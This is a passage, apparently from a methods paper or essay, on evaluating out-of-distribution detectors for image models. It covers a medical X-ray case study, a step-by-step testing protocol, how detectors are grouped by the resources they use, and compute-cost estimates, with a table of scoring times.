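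Cao and colleagues also tuned and tested on different OOD datasets. In the first X-ray test, they had 14 collections of unrelated images, tuned on three drawn at random and tested on the rest. The best method on average was a simple binary classifier that used the diagnostic network's features. Shafaei and colleagues had found that a binary classifier generalised badly after training on one outlier dataset. Cao and colleagues suspect that theirs was more reliable because it was trained on three.

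They describe their best methods as "almost opposite" to those of Shafaei and colleagues, even though they used the same code for the methods both studies tested. They attribute this to the different data and tasks. A hospital therefore can't rely on a ranking from ordinary photographs, even a carefully produced one.

For a user, the protocol could be:

1. List the kinds of unfamiliar input that the system is likely to receive, and collect examples of each from several sources.
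2. Give every candidate the resources that will exist in practice, including old OOD examples if there are any.
3. Tune on some sources and test on others. A user with no OOD examples for tuning should set the threshold from a tolerable rate of false alarms on ID data.
4. Report missed inputs and false alarms at that threshold, separately for each kind of input.
5. Report setup time, running time and storage. Cao and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour detector offered the best balance of time and accuracy. But it has to keep training images, which may be unacceptable if they show patients.

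### Are the access groups arbitrary?

One could object that there are other ways to group the detectors. For example, the complexity correction could go with the detectors that use one model, or every extra model could go in a separate group.

The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of judgement, but if a paper lists the resources each detector uses, readers can redraw them and check whether the ranking changes. In the regrouped table, moving the complexity correction into the one-model group doesn't change the order at the top, because the correction averages 0.799 while intrinsic dimension with likelihood averages 0.906 on the same flow. Moving reconstruction into that group would nearly tie it with the leading diffusion detector, so that boundary matters. It is also one of the easier ones to defend, since the encoder learned from more than a million labelled photographs.

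Very fine groups are a more practical problem, since three of the four groups in the same table have only one member. Broad groups with controls for each resource are probably more useful than a separate group for every combination of resources.

### Does the full set of tests cost too much?

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of datasets, but most of the heavy computation grows more slowly because each dataset needs only one backbone. For example, the same CIFAR-10 model can be used in every test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

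Kamkari and colleagues report about seven hours on one graphics card for each flow and four for each diffusion model. Their nine datasets would take about 63 hours for the flows and 36 for the diffusion models, or 99 hours for 64 tests. Three seeds would raise this to about 300 hours, or twelve and a half days on one card. That is a nontrivial amount of computing, but many research groups could manage it.

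Scoring can cost more than training. Testing four datasets in every direction with 500 images from each means scoring 8,000 images, since each of the four models has to process all four sets. At the speeds that Javid and colleagues measured for one image at a time, the totals are:

| Detector | Seconds per image | Time for 8,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 0.15 | 20 minutes |
| DUO | 0.28 | 37 minutes |
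| DiffPath | 0.29 | 39 minutes |
| DDPM-OOD | 3.62 | 8 hours |
| EigenScore | 9.48 | 21 hours |
| LMD | 190.85 | 18 days |

Processing images in batches would reduce some of these times. For a detector as slow as LMD, a researcher could use 100 images from each dataset, which would take three and a half days. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 would then be about 0.02. That is too large to distinguish two detectors with similar AUROCs, but easily small enough to show that a detector fails in one direction.

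The objection is stronger for large images, where training even one diffusion model can take a lot of compute. Using fewer datasets is reasonable then, as long as the researchers choose them before seeing the scores and still test each pair in both directions.
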